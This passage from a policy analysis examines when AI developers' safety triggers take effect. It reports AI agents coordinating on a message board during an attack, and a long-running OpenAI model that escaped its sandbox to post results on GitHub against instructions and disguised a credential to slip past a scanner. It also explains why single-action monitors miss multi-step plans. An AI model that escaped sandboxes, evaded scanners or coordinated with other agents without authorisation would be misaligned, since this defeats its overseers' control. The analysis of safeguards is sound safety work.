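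General capability measures would have given little warning of the agents' coordination, because a benchmark score or time horizon normally describes one agent working alone. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it worked.

Numbers matter in another way too. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board, and each agent acts independently. The chance that at least one of n agents does so is:

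**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n**

If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with 100 agents and about 95% with 30,000. Once a board exists, other agents can join without having had the idea. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but it shows why a careful test of a few hundred agents might find nothing before a much larger run went wrong.

### An earlier pause over long-running work

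OpenAI had already stopped using one model internally because of its behaviour. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI described the case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. This model spent an hour finding a way out and posted the results on GitHub. In another incident, a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it through and explained why in its reasoning.

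OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. A check on single actions can miss a plan in which each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

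This is good evidence that longer independent work brings new kinds of failure, though the model also differed from earlier ones in its training and general ability. The ExploitGym results help separate these causes. OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to join the message board. A model's time horizon could therefore be a useful sign that it needs monitoring over longer periods. But time horizon measures capability rather than behaviour. In one training run behind the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on, and only examining the model's behaviour could have revealed this.

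OpenAI had applied the lessons of its earlier pause mostly to staff use of its models. It mainly monitored coding agents inside the company and major training runs, and did not monitor all tests that used tools. The company restored the long-running model with better supervision while other agents were building their message boards in places it barely monitored.

### Why a trigger at release comes too late

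A trigger tied to release would never have applied to the research model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. A trigger at the end of training would have come late, since agents were leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. Testing a finished model cannot prevent harm that the model does during training or the test.

A trigger based on training compute could take effect sooner. Following Heim and Koessler's idea of early, reversible precautions, a company could require secure test environments and monitoring for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. These precautions would cost the most when companies train many large but harmless models.

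Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers models that only its own staff use, but it gives the company 30 days to publish a new analysis if one of them looks much riskier. That may help outsiders understand a gradual change, but it would not have stopped an attack like this one. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and the attack was over five days later, while a 30-day deadline counted from 8 July would have fallen on 7 August.

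Anthropic's separate sabotage threshold probably would not apply either, because it requires extensive access, and a sandboxed agent is supposed to have almost none. The 24-hour review that Anthropic held before its staff used Claude Mythos Preview was better timed, but it missed problems that appeared in longer sessions.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and related models in July. It announced wider changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. OpenAI said it was slowing down mainly because of the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. It has said that Astra was not involved in the break-in.

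| Response | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Shutting down the research model and its relatives | Observed behaviour |
| Pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | A named danger, hacking |
| A two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Both of the above, along with rapid progress in research |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for "models of Sol capability or higher" | General capability |
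| Monitoring all other use of Astra with tools | A named danger, hacking |
| New rules for escalating incidents, including unauthorised coordination between agents | Observed behaviour |

The pause on Astra work was the clearest case of the written policy working as intended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results, and restarted it on 28 August.

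The monitoring rule is a general capability trigger because it covers any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever danger the model might pose. It applies during training and testing, and would very probably have covered the research model. But OpenAI gives no score for "Sol capability", so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule covers a particular model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, which gives the company a reason to decide that borderline models fall below the threshold.

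Triggers based on behaviour avoid the problem of choosing a score. They can also catch a weak model that behaves badly, but somebody has to notice the behaviour and act on it. The June alert worked, but staff let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change may matter more than the extra monitoring, because staff no longer need to make a confident judgement before stopping a test.

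OpenAI reacted much more strongly to a smaller breach in September. An agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The agent's behaviour triggered the pause, and OpenAI used general capability to decide which models it covered. Combining the two makes sense when a company does not yet know whether a fault is limited to one model.

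OpenAI also proposed in September that developers should make a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would come early enough to matter even for models that are never released, and developers could not skip it just because no listed danger had appeared. But the people writing a safety case still have to think of what could go wrong. A case written in April 2026 could easily have described the sandbox in detail and assumed that each agent would work alone.
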